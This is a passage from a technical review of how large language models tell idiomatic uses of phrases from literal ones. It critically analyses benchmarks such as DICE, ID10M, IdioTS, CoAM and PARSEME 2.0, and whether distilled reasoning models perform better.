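Small gaps in the table mean little. Across the three wordings, strict consistency had a standard deviation of 7 points for Llama 3.1 405B, 10 for GPT-4o and 16 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The GPT models also ran at temperature 1, where a model draws its answer at random according to its own probabilities. A model that gives the right label a probability of 95% will miss it about once in twenty tries, and these misses lower strict consistency sharply because every answer in a set must be right. Llama 3.1 ran at 0.6, which favours the likelier answer, so part of its 12-point lead over GPT-4o in strict consistency may come from the settings.

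### One solved pair in the prompt

In the one-shot condition, every prompt began with the same two solved examples, one using "play with fire" idiomatically and the other literally. GPT-4o gained the most among the strong models. Its strict consistency rose from 48.6% to 63.5%, the best result in the study. Llama 3.1 405B rose to 63.3%, and Llama 3 70B's score did not change.

Other models got much worse. Flan-T5-XXL fell from 32.9% to 1.5% because it now labelled almost everything literal. Llama 2 70B fell from 21.8% to 6.7%, with an even stronger preference for the idiomatic reading. Mi and colleagues suggest that seeing an idiom used literally conflicts with a model's expectations and leaves it uncertain. A simpler possible explanation for Flan-T5-XXL's fall is that it copied the label of the last example, "literal", as the Flan models apparently did on SemEval. Copying the label doesn't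 help on DICE, because the example is about a different phrase.

### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Mi and colleagues put much weight on the drop from accuracy to strict consistency. They take it, together with the variation between prompts, as a sign that models rely on shallow heuristics. But strict consistency has to be lower than accuracy for any model that makes scattered mistakes. If Llama 3.1 405B gets each sentence right with a probability of 0.885, independently of the others, its chance of getting all the sentences of an average phrase right is

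$$0.885^{5.1} \approx 0.53$$

Phrases have two, four or six sentences each, and allowing for this raises the expected score to about 54%. The observed score is 60.4%, so the model was more consistent than it would have been if its errors were scattered. This calculation is not in the DICE paper, but it can be done from the paper's published averages. For GPT-4o, the same method gives an expected score of 42 to 44%, against an observed 48.6%. All the other models in the table down to Llama 2 70B also beat their expected scores.

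If a model instead classified every use of 77% of the phrases correctly and gave each of the other 23% a fixed label regardless of context, its accuracy would also be 88.5%. Its strict consistency would be 77%, which is higher than Llama 3.1's. A low strict consistency can therefore come from ignoring context or from occasional mistakes, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

Together, the two consistency scores for Llama 3.1 405B imply that about 60% of phrases had no errors, 38% had errors in only one of the two readings, and 2% had errors in both. If errors in the two readings were independent, about 4% of phrases should have had errors in both. The errors on a phrase therefore tend to occur in only one reading, as they would if the model leaned towards one reading of that phrase. This is better evidence for the researchers' view than the overall drop, but it is still weak,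 because it rests on a difference of eight or ten phrases and there is almost no difference for GPT-4o (8.0% against 8.8%).

*Stands to Reason* checked a sample of the larger models' supposedly wrong answers on DICE and judged 40 to 47% of them valid because the label was wrong or the sentence was ambiguous. Under strict consistency, a single bad label is enough for a model to lose credit for the whole phrase. The DICE paper gives no human score, but a person who disagreed with one label in twenty would score only about 77% on this measure.

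The paper's subtitle, *How LLMs Fail to Grasp Context*, fits Llama 2 13B, which did barely better than giving every sentence the same label, but not Llama 3.1 405B, which reached 88.5% accuracy on DICE. A model that used only the phrase could not exceed 50%, so Llama 3.1 405B's answers must have depended on something outside the phrase.

### Fifteen words against twenty-eight

A model that told the idiomatic sentences in DICE from the literal ones may not have used the meaning of the context, because the two sets come from different sources and differ in length. The literal sentences are synthetic and average 15.4 words. The idiomatic sentences were written by people for other purposes and average 28.1 words. In the solved examples in the one-shot prompt, the idiomatic "play with fire" appears in a 29-word sentence about Unionists and the national interest, and the literal one in a 15-word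 sentence about a man poking embers with a stick.

A classifier that counted words might therefore do quite well on DICE, and one that picked up GPT-4's style might do even better. Nobody has published such a baseline, but word choice alone predicted most of the labels in IdiomX, another dataset with many LLM-written sentences.

The risk is greatest for a model fine-tuned on DICE, which could learn from the labels that short sentences tend to be literal. A prompted model gets no labels or only two, and there is no obvious reason why it should connect short sentences with literal meaning. But the synthetic sentences may also be easier because GPT-4 was instructed to make the literal sense clear, and it tended to add clues such as locomotives and embers. Literal uses in ordinary text may come with weaker clues. Replacing the synthetic half with natural sentences of similar length would resolve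 both the length and the clue questions, though such sentences are hard to find for many of these idioms.

### Frequent idioms and likely sentences

People process familiar idioms more easily than rare ones, and Mi and colleagues tested whether the same is true of models. They estimated each idiom's frequency from enTenTen, a web corpus of 52 billion words, counting all inflected forms of its words in their usual order. They then fitted a straight line to accuracy against frequency for idioms with fewer than 100,000 occurrences.

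For nine of the thirteen models, overall accuracy was not consistently related to how frequent a phrase was. Mi and colleagues attribute this to two opposing trends. On more frequent phrases, models tended to do better with literal sentences and worse with idiomatic ones. They suggest that a model has seen common phrases used both ways and falls back on the literal reading when it cannot use the context, but say this needs further study.

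The counting method may explain part of these trends. A search for the words of an idiom also finds literal uses, and some phrases are frequent mainly because their literal use is common. "In the bag", for example, must appear often in sentences about shopping and luggage. A model that favoured each phrase's more common reading would produce the same trends. Counting idiomatic uses separately would test this explanation, but it would first require labelling the uses in the corpus as idiomatic or literal.

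They also looked at likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to a sentence. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the likelihood of a sentence $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product of those predictions:

$$P(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P\left(y^{(t)} \mid y^{(<t)}\right)$$

The Llama models did better on sentences to which they assigned a higher probability, especially literal ones. In the Flan-T5 models, this relation was absent or reversed. The researchers could not obtain probabilities for the three largest Llama models, so the result does not cover the two models with the best scores in the table.

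Llama's better performance on likely sentences may reflect little more than better performance on short ones. Every additional token multiplies a sentence's likelihood by a number below 1, so long sentences are almost always less likely than short ones. If each token had a probability of 0.1, a 15-token sentence would have a likelihood of $10^{-15}$ and a 28-token sentence one of $10^{-28}$, even though their tokens are equally predictable. Averaging over the tokens would remove most of this effect.

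In a later study, *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, the same researchers (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) trained simple classifiers to predict which sentences a model would get wrong. Classifiers given only a sentence's average log-likelihood or a similar summary often failed to predict errors on DICE and on metaphor datasets. For several of the larger models tested, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, the F1 score was 0, meaning that the classifier caught no errors. Predictions improved substantially with more detailed measures, such as how surprising individual words were and how much each word helped to predict the next. A sentence's overall likelihood thus seems to be a poor guide to whether a model will read its idiom correctly.

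### When removing the context helps

Mi and colleagues support their case with an earlier paper, *No Context Needed* (Cheng and Bhat, 2024), which reported that general-purpose models often reason better about idioms without context. Cheng and Bhat tested versions of BART (about 400 million parameters in its large version) and Mistral-7B on two tasks.

Cheng and Bhat's first experiment used IMPLI, a dataset that tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. In a typical pair, the sentences are identical except that the first contains "squaring the circle" and the second "handling things". They defined the context as the words the two sentences share. When they removed it, leaving only the idiom and its paraphrase, accuracy rose by up to 3.89% for general-purpose models and fell by up to 2.24% for models with additional training on idioms.

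The gain makes sense because words that appear in both sentences can't show whether the paraphrase is right, and a model that judges by overlap may treat them as a sign that the second sentence follows from the first. Removing them makes the comparison easier. Context may still be useful for deciding whether a phrase is idiomatic or literal.

In the second task, the models read a short narrative containing an idiom and judged whether a proposed next sentence was acceptable. Here almost all of them did worse without the sentences around the idiom, and worse still when the rest of the idiom's own sentence was also removed. Cheng and Bhat also replaced the idioms with random strings, so that a model could infer their meaning only from context. Most models then depended more on the narrative, and one of the idiom-trained versions of BART did as much as 17.77% worse without it.

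Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues found that giving their encoders the sentences before and after the target did not always significantly improve literal–idiomatic labelling. The sentence that contains the phrase is often enough. For example, if a locomotive "blows off steam", the phrase is literal.

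## Finding idioms in running text

Every prompt in DICE names the phrase to judge. Ordinary text doesn't mark its idioms, so a translation system has to find them before it can treat them differently. This is harder than labelling a given phrase, because a model can also overlook an idiom, mark a phrase that has no idiomatic sense or include one word too many. Random guessing labels a given phrase correctly half the time, but it is much less likely to pick out an idiom, because an eight-word sentence contains 28 stretches of two or more adjacent words, and usually no more than one or two are idioms.

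Prompted LLMs did better than trained systems at finding idioms in running text on one benchmark in 2025 and worse on another. In 2026, small trained taggers won a competition covering 17 languages. Much of the difference in results comes from the labels available for training those systems.

### Marking an idiom and scoring the result

A common method is begin-inside-outside (BIO) tagging. The first word of an idiom gets the tag B, each further word gets I, and all other words get O. Suppose a model includes the "to" in "to break the ice", while the reference answer does not:

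| | She | told | a | joke | to | break | the | ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | O | O | O | O | O | B | I | I |
| Model | O | O | O | O | B | I | I | I |

*Easy as PIE?* (Golan Hashiloni, Hefetz and Bar, 2025) uses this pair of phrases to show how strict exact matching is. Because the model included one extra word, its answer counts as both a missed idiom and a false positive, so its F1 is 0. Token matching compares individual words. The model found all three reference words and added one, so its precision is 75%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 86%.

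A third measure is macro-F1 over the three tags. If the example sentence were the whole test, the model would score 0 for B, 80% for I and 89% for O, or 56% on average. Marking one extra word lowers the score sharply here too, because it puts the B in the wrong place. But the O tag raises every model's score. In the English test set of ID10M, a benchmark that uses this measure, 2,755 of the 3,287 tokens are O. A model that never marked anything would score 91% on that tag and 30% overall.

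BIO tags can't represent an expression with a gap, such as "pick me up", and ID10M leaves such idioms out. The CoAM corpus numbers the expressions in a sentence instead, so "pick" and "up" can share a number while "me" has none.

### ID10M's automatic training labels

Tedeschi, Martelli and Navigli (2022), in *ID10M*, wanted training data in ten languages, which was too much to label by hand. They took expressions from Wiktionary, searched for them in Wikipedia sentences, and gave every occurrence the label that Wiktionary gives the expression. On its own, this method would label every "piece of cake" as idiomatic, even when the phrase refers to actual cake.

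They therefore added an automatic check based on the same idea as Zeng and Bhat's test of fit. Multilingual BERT produces one vector for the expression and another for its context, and the program labels the expression idiomatic if their cosine similarity is 0.4 or less. On the test data, the check agreed with human annotators about 83% of the time. It made more mistakes on literal uses than on idiomatic ones.

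The test labels are better because they come from professional annotators, who labelled about 200 sentences in each of four languages: English, German, Italian and Spanish. Tedeschi and colleagues then trained a tagger, built on multilingual BERT, on the automatic labels. In German, Italian and Spanish it scored between 94% and 97% on idioms that appeared in its training data, but only between 52% and 57% on new ones. In English the two scores were close, at 79% and 76%. The tagger's most common mistake was to mark a literal use as an idiom, as in "Her aunt is a great cook, do you want a piece of cake?" Tedeschi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where most occurrences of such phrases are labelled as idioms.

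### Prompting LLMs on the same sentences

Golan Hashiloni and colleagues gave the ID10M test sentences to LLMs without any fine-tuning. Their basic prompt defined an idiom, told the model to leave literal uses unmarked, and asked for a list of the idioms exactly as they appear in the sentence. They then tried several additions, alone and in combination:

- ten solved examples, half of them containing idioms;
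- self-consistency, in which the model answers five times and only idioms that appear in most of the answers count;
- chain of thought, in which the model explains its decision before giving the list;
- CoTGen, in which it also writes idiomatic and literal example sentences for each candidate;
- CoTBest, in which it explains its decision and then returns at most one idiom, the one it is surest of.

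The researchers developed the prompts on GPT-4o-mini and reused them for the larger GPT-4o and for open models from Meta and Alibaba. They tested two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with only the basic prompt. The table gives the average F1 over the three tags, in percent.

| System | English | German | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained baseline (Tedeschi and colleagues) | 77.1 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 64.4 |
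| GPT-4o-mini, basic prompt | 83.9 | 70.7 | 68.7 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, examples and CoTBest | 91.2 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o, examples and CoTBest | 90.7 | 87.8 | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| o3-mini, basic prompt | 86.9 | 81.5 | 73.7 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, basic prompt | 86.4 | 85.7 | 79.6 | 75.3 |

The best LLM beat the trained baseline in every language, by 14 points in English and 18 in Spanish but only 2 in German. Results depended heavily on the prompt. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 15 points below the baseline in German. Solved examples and explanations both helped, but self-consistency made hardly any difference.

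Some of this success depends on the test. Its English part has 159 idiomatic and 41 literal expressions in 200 sentences, which suggests one candidate per sentence. CoTBest's limit of one idiom therefore suits this test better than it would suit a newspaper article. The limit was not decisive, though, since ordinary chain of thought reached 89.9% in English with the same examples. The test labels are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. The four languages were chosen partly on results, since the researchers dropped Japanese and Turkish after GPT-4o-mini scored poorly on their idioms, at about 34% and 59%.

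Golan Hashiloni and colleagues also adapted MAGPIE, by joining the five sentences of each example into one text and asking for the idioms in it. As with DISC, a model loses points for correctly finding an idiom that MAGPIE did not label. GPT-4o did best on a sample of 400 texts, with 71.4%. Its recall was 83% but its precision only 65%, as one would expect if many of its "false" idioms were real. The researchers saw such cases but assumed they were rare.

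### Forty-three errors in English

One ID10M test sentence is "A rock has broken the ice covering a lake." GPT-4o-mini listed "broken the ice" as a candidate idiom, explained that the rock had physically broken the ice, and returned an empty list. It usually got such sentences right. The researchers reviewed its answers to all 200 English sentences and found 43 errors. Only two of these were literal uses mistaken for idioms, about one in twenty of the test's 41 literal expressions.

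Boundary errors were much more common, at 24 of the 43. Most involved a small word such as "to" or "a", and the reference labels are inconsistent about these words, with "hold a candle" in one place and "hold a candle to" in another. In seven more cases the reference label was wrong. The model missed an idiom only four times, and one of these sentences is about a road that comes to a dead end at a lake, which many readers would call literal. The paper does not say what the other six errors were.

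At least 31 of the 43 errors therefore provide little evidence about whether the model understood the sentence. The English score of 91.2% thus looks like an underestimate, though a similar review of the baseline's errors might raise its score too.

### IdioTS and the habit of saying yes

LLMs looked much worse in a test from the previous year. *A Hard Nut to Crack* (De Luca Fornaciari, Altuna and colleagues, 2024) introduced IdioTS, a set of English sentences written to be difficult. Eight language professionals wrote 164 sentences using 93 idioms, and the researchers wrote 86 distractors that contain no idiom but resemble one.

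Some distractors keep the whole phrase, as in "I didn't know Bob's your uncle," while others use only some of its words. The distractor for "like talking to a brick wall" is about talking about the charm of brick walls, and the one for "make a living" is about making a living room cosier. Distractors of this second kind don't test whether a model can tell two readings of a phrase apart, because they can't be read as containing the idiom.

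The researchers tested three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They asked each model whether a sentence contained an idiom, which one, and what it meant.

| Model | Idiomatic sentences correct | Distractors correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 0% | 65.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89.6% | 20.9% | 66.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 98.8% | 8.1% | 67.6% |

Llama 2 labeled every sentence as containing an idiom, and the other two models were barely more accurate. When a model correctly flagged a sentence as containing an idiom, it identified the wrong phrase in 10% to 16% of cases. For example, Llama 2 missed "go out on a limb" and instead labeled "used the old model" as an idiom for using something no longer fashionable. Mistral made the same kind of error with an instruction to "cut and tighten" a slack rope.

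De Luca Fornaciari and colleagues suggest that the models associated these phrases mainly with their idiomatic meanings, and that asking for an idiom may push a model to supply one. Both probably played a part. In 47 to 55 of the 86 distractors, the models wrongly reported the idiom that the sentence was designed to suggest, and most of their other false answers were about unrelated words. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Golan Hashiloni and colleagues used nearly the same role and definition of an idiom with GPT-4o-mini, which rarely made this mistake. However, their prompt also explicitly told the model to leave literal uses unmarked, and ID10M's literal sentences were not written to mislead. Nobody has published IdioTS results for a frontier model.

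### CoAM and its annotators' conventions

A fine-tuned model beat all the prompted ones on CoAM, a corpus of 1,301 English sentences from news, commentary, TED talks and the web. The corpus covers every type of multiword expression, including many that most people would not call idioms, such as "at least", "of course" and "stand for".

People also find the task hard. Two annotators marked each sentence independently, and their exact-match agreement was only 37.3%, mostly because they overlooked valid expressions. Two reviewers then settled the differences. Even after that, a search for expressions marked in one place but not in another found 147 missing labels. Against the final labels, the annotators averaged an F1 of 56.5%, and the best reached 72.0%.

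The table combines results from Ide and colleagues and Golan Hashiloni and colleagues, in percent. The first three columns of numbers use exact matching.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, token matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, fine-tuned | 63.8 | 52.8 | 57.8 | 65.6 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 63.1 | 43.6 | 51.6 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 51.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 | 54.3 |
| MWEasWSD, fine-tuned BERT with a dictionary | 49.0 | 36.7 | 41.9 | 46.7 |
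| GPT-4o, prompted | 37.2 | 44.1 | 40.3 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 26.1 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 38.3 |

The winning system is itself an LLM, and the small specialised system in the table, MWEasWSD, scored lower than both reasoning models. MWEasWSD can find only expressions listed in the dictionary WordNet, which contains 161 of the 381 in the test, so its recall could not exceed 42%.

The two benchmarks differ most in the data used to train their systems. ID10M's baseline was trained on tens of thousands of sentences per language, but a program had labelled them, often wrongly where the use was literal. Qwen was fine-tuned on only 780 sentences, but they were labelled by the same process as the test set. Fine-tuning raised its F1 by 27 points over the best prompted result for the same model. It can hardly have learned hundreds of new expressions from so few sentences, so it more likely learned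 which kinds of expression these annotators mark. GPT-4o, for example, lost points for marking "key to success" and "comes to an end", which a different team might well have accepted as idioms.

Putting such conventions into the prompt did not work. The prompts already contained CoAM's definition of a multiword expression, and adding solved examples lowered the scores of all three models tested with them. A longer prompt based on another project's annotation guidelines lowered GPT-4o-mini's token-matching F1 from 25.6% to 21.2%. Giving an LLM SemEval's rules might therefore help less than hoped, although a stronger model may follow long guidelines better.

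The output format also affects scores. Ide and colleagues asked Qwen to return every word of the sentence on its own line with a tag, and it scored 1.4% without examples and 12.9% with five. The same model reached 30.3% when Golan Hashiloni and colleagues asked for a simple list, along with an explanation and repeated answers. Much of the apparent benefit of fine-tuning in the first study therefore probably came from learning the output format.

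Expressions with gaps remain a weakness even after fine-tuning. Qwen found 57% of the continuous expressions but only 17% of those with a gap, such as "in his own hands". The human annotators found 52% and 42%, respectively.

### PARSEME 2.0

The largest recent comparison is a competition run by PARSEME, an international network of researchers who study multiword expressions. *Edition 2.0 of the PARSEME Shared Task on Multilingual Identification and Paraphrasing* (Scholivet, Savary and colleagues, 2026) describes its two tasks. One was to find every multiword expression in texts in 17 languages, including French, Japanese and Ancient Greek but not English. The other was to rewrite sentences without their idioms. To keep the test out of LLMs' training data, the organisers used sentences that had never appeared with PARSEME labels.

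Ten systems, including the organisers' baseline, entered the first task. The table gives exact-match scores, in percent, for the five that covered all 17 languages and used a pretrained language model. "New" expressions are those that the annotators had not marked in the training or development data.

| System | Model | F1, all | F1, known | Precision, new | Recall, new | F1, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
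| MTLB-STRUCT | Multilingual BERT, fine-tuned | 57.3 | 77.5 | 26.7 | 21.4 | 23.8 |
| Sahara-Tokenizers | Multilingual BERT, fine-tuned | 48.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 | 24.9 | 20.0 |
| IPN | Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 28.4 | 56.3 | 9.6 | 36.1 | 15.2 |
| Baseline | gpt-oss, prompted | 23.3 | 48.3 | 8.0 | 29.2 | 12.5 |
| MorphoFiltered-Gemini | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite with a grammatical filter | 17.1 | 24.7 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 10.5 |

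The trained taggers clearly outperformed the LLMs. MTLB-STRUCT, a 2020 system, scored twice as high as the best LLM, even though that LLM was also fine-tuned. The CoAM comparison included no system of this kind, which tags words directly and needs no dictionary. Ide and colleagues left that method to future work, so an LLM's lead over small models on CoAM may not hold once such taggers are tested.

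Most of MTLB-STRUCT's advantage came from known expressions. Qwen3 and gpt-oss found more of the new ones than MTLB-STRUCT, but about nine in ten of the new expressions they marked did not match the annotations. The advantage disappeared in two of the three languages with the least training data. In Ancient Greek, which had no training data, the prompted baseline came first with 11.1%, and MTLB-STRUCT scored 1.8%. In Dutch, with 133 labelled expressions, Qwen3 came first with 27.3%, ahead of MTLB-STRUCT at 24.2%. But in Egyptian, with 103 labelled expressions, both BERT taggers scored above 18%, and the best LLM scored 5.5%.

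Roscan and Nisioi (2026) won the Romanian part with a fine-tuned Romanian BERT, described in *Archaeology at WE-2026 PARSEME 2.0 Subtask 1 and 2*. They argue that LLMs lack the precision to mark where an expression starts and ends. The Romanian scores suggest that this is only part of the problem, because their tagger led the prompted baseline by 55 points under exact matching and by 43 under token matching, which forgives most boundary errors. Bagdasarov, Alves and Teich (2026) also found, in *Cheese it up*, that the encoder CamemBERT beat LLMs at finding multiword expressions in French.

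These entries are too limited to support Scholivet and colleagues' conclusion that modern LLMs seem to have brought little progress on this task. No frontier model took part, the baseline's prompt was deliberately simple, and teams had little time to develop anything complex. The results also don't show how well the systems handled literal uses. Scholivet and colleagues name literal uses as one of the difficulties, giving the example of a Japanese phrase that literally means "before breakfast" and idiomatically means "very easy", but they report no separate score for them.

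All five entries in the rewriting task used LLMs. The Romanian team used its BERT tagger to find the expression and GPT-4o to rewrite the sentence, and did much better than the baseline in that language. Every sentence in this task contained an idiom, so the task didn't test whether systems would leave literal phrases unchanged.

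## Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

With a basic prompt, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than GPT-4o-mini at finding idioms in running text. But those models differ in much more than reasoning, so the comparison can't show what reasoning contributed. *Stands to Reason* (preprint August 2025, LREC May 2026) isolates the effect of reasoning better by comparing five reasoning models with the ordinary models DeepSeek built them from, mostly on labelling marked phrases. At 14 billion parameters and above, the reasoning models' macro-F1 was 0.017 to 0.035 higher on average, but at 7 billion, the reasoning model's was 0.167 lower.

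### Distilled models and their originals

A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out a chain of thought before it answers. Given "He stood in the stream until he got cold feet", it might first write that "cold feet" can mean a loss of nerve, then that the man is standing in water, and then answer "literal". Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so its answer can draw on a definition or clue it has already written. However, the written steps don't always accurately show how the model reached its answer.

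Distillation means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. DeepSeek collected reasoning from its large R1 model and used it to fine-tune existing models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in four sizes and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each distilled model has the same size and design as the model it was fine-tuned from, but has learned to imitate R1's reasoning. The difference between the two models' scores combines the effects of the extra training and of writing a chain of thought. The study did not test a distilled model without reasoning, which would have separated the two effects.

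DeepSeek built the two smallest distilled models from Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had trained further on about a trillion tokens of mathematical data, rather than from the general Qwen2.5. If a distilled 7B model does worse than the general one, the cause may be the mathematical training rather than the reasoning, so the researchers tested the Math models too.

### Scores with and without reasoning

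On the three detection datasets, models had to label each use of an expression as idiomatic or literal, and the prompt gave no examples or labelling rules. When a model's output had no clear label, GPT-4o was used to guess the model's label from that output. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over five runs.

| Model | FLUTE | SemEval | MAGPIE | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.849 | 0.458 | 0.430 | 0.366 |
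| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.551 | 0.484 | 0.495 | 0.482 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 0.577 | 0.533 | 0.516 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.921 | 0.737 | 0.786 | 0.710 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.691 | 0.404 | 0.482 | 0.507 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.812 | 0.585 | 0.626 | 0.462 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.924 | 0.586 | 0.823 | 0.800 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 0.929 | 0.573 | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.914 | 0.612 | 0.888 | 0.873 |
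| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 0.948 | 0.641 | 0.890 | 0.866 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.921 | 0.658 | 0.778 | 0.816 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 0.947 | 0.628 | 0.873 | 0.857 |

The best MAGPIE score, 0.890, is close to that of the best fine-tuned model and to the 0.896 that Phelps and colleagues reported for GPT-4. The fine-tuned model's idiomatic F1 of 0.955 corresponds to a macro-F1 of 0.89 to 0.92, on a slightly different set of sentences. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't explain the high score, because the ordinary Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.888.

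On MAGPIE and DICE, the larger models with weaker originals gained more from distillation. The 14B and 70B originals scored around 0.8, and their distilled versions scored about 0.86 or 0.87. The 32B original was already at that level, and its distilled version scored almost the same. All three distilled models scored between 0.857 and 0.890 on both datasets, which suggests that something other than reasoning ability limits the scores.

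Step-by-step reasoning made little difference on SemEval, where the larger models scored between 0.57 and 0.66 with or without it. This would be expected if SemEval's unstated labelling rules are the main obstacle. It is harder to explain why the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B scored highest, at 0.737, ahead of models up to ten times its size. The results for individual languages help little, because the paper gives the distilled Llama's loss on English as 0.066 in one place and 0.037 in another.

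At 7B, the third comparison shows that most of the drop in scores came before reasoning training. The Math model's score on DICE had already fallen from 0.710 to 0.507, which is about chance. Reasoning training then recovered 0.12 to 0.18 on each of the other three datasets but nothing on DICE.

The 1.5B model's average rose by only 0.006 from the original to the distilled version, because a large loss on FLUTE offset gains elsewhere. Those gains mean little, since the original's scores on MAGPIE and DICE are close to what a model would get by always giving the same label, and the distilled model's 0.499 on DICE is what random guessing would give.

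### Knowing an idiom and applying it

A model can go wrong because it doesn't know the idiom or because it misjudges whether the idiomatic meaning applies. To distinguish these causes, three of the researchers each read the same 300 reasoning outputs, 30 from each distilled model on MAGPIE and 30 on DICE. In half of the outputs, the model's answer matched the dataset's label. The researchers gave each output one score, from 0 to 3, for whether it contained a valid definition of the idiom, and a second for how well it used the context to decide between the readings.

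The 1.5B model did badly on both, and the researchers attributed most of its correct answers to chance. The 7B model often lacked an accurate definition too. Its reasoning was similar to the larger models' when its answer was right and to the 1.5B model's when its answer was wrong.

Models with 14B or more parameters usually defined the idiom well even when their answer was marked wrong. The quality of their reasoning varied more, but it was still fairly good for many of the "wrong" answers, and the researchers noticed that these answers tended to involve subtle sentences. They conclude that even the largest models struggle to use context. That is a strong conclusion to draw from these samples, because the researchers also found many of the "wrong" answers acceptable, which left only six to ten clear errors per large model and dataset.

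If small models fail because they lack a definition, giving them one should help. The researchers had the distilled 32B model define every expression in FLUTE and DICE, then added its definitions to the prompts of the three smaller distilled models. On FLUTE, the 1.5B model rose from 0.577 to 0.663 and the 7B model from 0.812 to 0.864, but neither improved on DICE.

FLUTE asks whether a paraphrase agrees with a sentence containing the idiom, so a definition supplies much of the answer. In DICE, the definition of "play with fire" as doing something risky doesn't settle whether the sentence is about risk or a campfire. The ordinary Qwen2.5 7B also scored 0.710 on DICE without any definition, so a missing definition can't be the main reason its distilled relative scored at chance.

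The researchers regard added definitions as safe because none of the losses was statistically significant. But the 14B model lost 0.021 on both datasets, and a test based on only five runs can easily miss a real loss of that size.

### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning did not go with better answers in this study, although DeepSeek had reported that R1's chains of thought grew longer as its performance improved during training. For the three larger models, the correlation between output length and correctness was between −0.12 and −0.18 on MAGPIE and DICE, so longer outputs were wrong slightly more often. The strongest correlation was −0.31, for the 70B model on FLUTE. On SemEval, most correlations were close to zero.

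The difficulty of the sentences could explain the link between long reasoning and errors, since a model probably writes more about difficult sentences and is also more likely to get them wrong. To measure the effect of length, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the model and the sentence the same.

### Disputed labels in MAGPIE and DICE

The researchers first sampled only MAGPIE, but they added DICE because many MAGPIE labels were wrong and some sentences did not contain the expression. For each distilled model and dataset, they counted how many of the 15 answers marked wrong were valid because the label was incorrect or the sentence was ambiguous.

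| Distilled model | DICE, valid out of 15 | MAGPIE, valid out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | 0 | 1 |
| 14B | 6 | 9 |
| 32B | 7 | 5 |
| 70B | 6 | 5 |

For the larger models, between 33% and 60% of the sampled "errors" were therefore acceptable answers. The distilled 32B model has a macro-F1 of 0.866 on DICE, and since DICE is balanced, its accuracy must be about 87%. If 7 in 15 of its errors are acceptable, the share of acceptable answers is

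$$0.87 + 0.13 \times \frac{7}{15} \approx 0.93$$

Fifteen answers are a very small sample, though. Seven out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 25% to 70%, which would put the result between 90% and 96%. The samples also partly overlap, so combining them adds less information than it seems to. And the correction covers only answers that disagree with their labels. Some answers that agree may match a wrong label, and a fair audit would check those as well.

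If 13% of the model's answers are marked wrong and almost half of those are acceptable, roughly 6% of DICE has a wrong or debatable label, and more if some of the model's other answers match bad labels. This also explains the zeros for the small models. A model that is guessing makes errors throughout the dataset, so only about one in sixteen would be on a disputed sentence. A strong model gets most of the clear sentences right, so disputed ones make up a much larger share of its errors. Differences such as the 0.007 between the two 32B models on DICE are too small to interpret with labels of this quality.

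Most of the disputed sentences in DICE are in its idiomatic half, whose labels come from older datasets, mainly MAGPIE. The use of older data also weakens the paper's claim that there is "no chance" of contamination on DICE. The literal sentences were new, but MAGPIE had been public since 2020.

Better annotators would not remove all disagreement, because some sentences support both readings. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) had six people label 200 English sentences, half of which came from a source that classed them as literal. The labels were "fully literal", two kinds of figurative use, and "figurative and literal" for phrases with both readings active. For the literal sentences, annotators chose "fully literal" in only 148 of 300 judgements, "figurative and literal" in 110, and a label with no literal meaning in 42. Their judgements of the idiomatic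 sentences were much more uniform, with 272 of 300 assigning no literal meaning. Each sentence came with an image that the annotators were told to ignore, which may have influenced some of them. But the results suggest that a two-way label fits literal uses of idioms particularly badly, even though these uses best test whether a model reads the context.

### Newer reasoning models

The distilled models date from January 2025. Many newer models let the user switch reasoning on and off, so the same model can be compared with and without a chain of thought, which *Stands to Reason* could not do. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 40 open and seven closed models, though not on idioms. On Fig-QA, which tests other figurative language, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 10.7 points, and the gain was significant at every Qwen3 size from 4B to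 32B.

Reasoning can also push a model towards a more literal reading. People who hear "some boys play" usually conclude that not all of them do. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B drew that conclusion 28 percentage points less often, and GPT-5 showed a similar shift at high reasoning effort. Kou and colleagues also cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning short at various points and made it answer. It chose the "not all" reading 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% when it finished reasoning. Nobody seems to have tried interrupting a model's reasoning about idioms, which could show whether it settles on a reading before or after it has considered the context.

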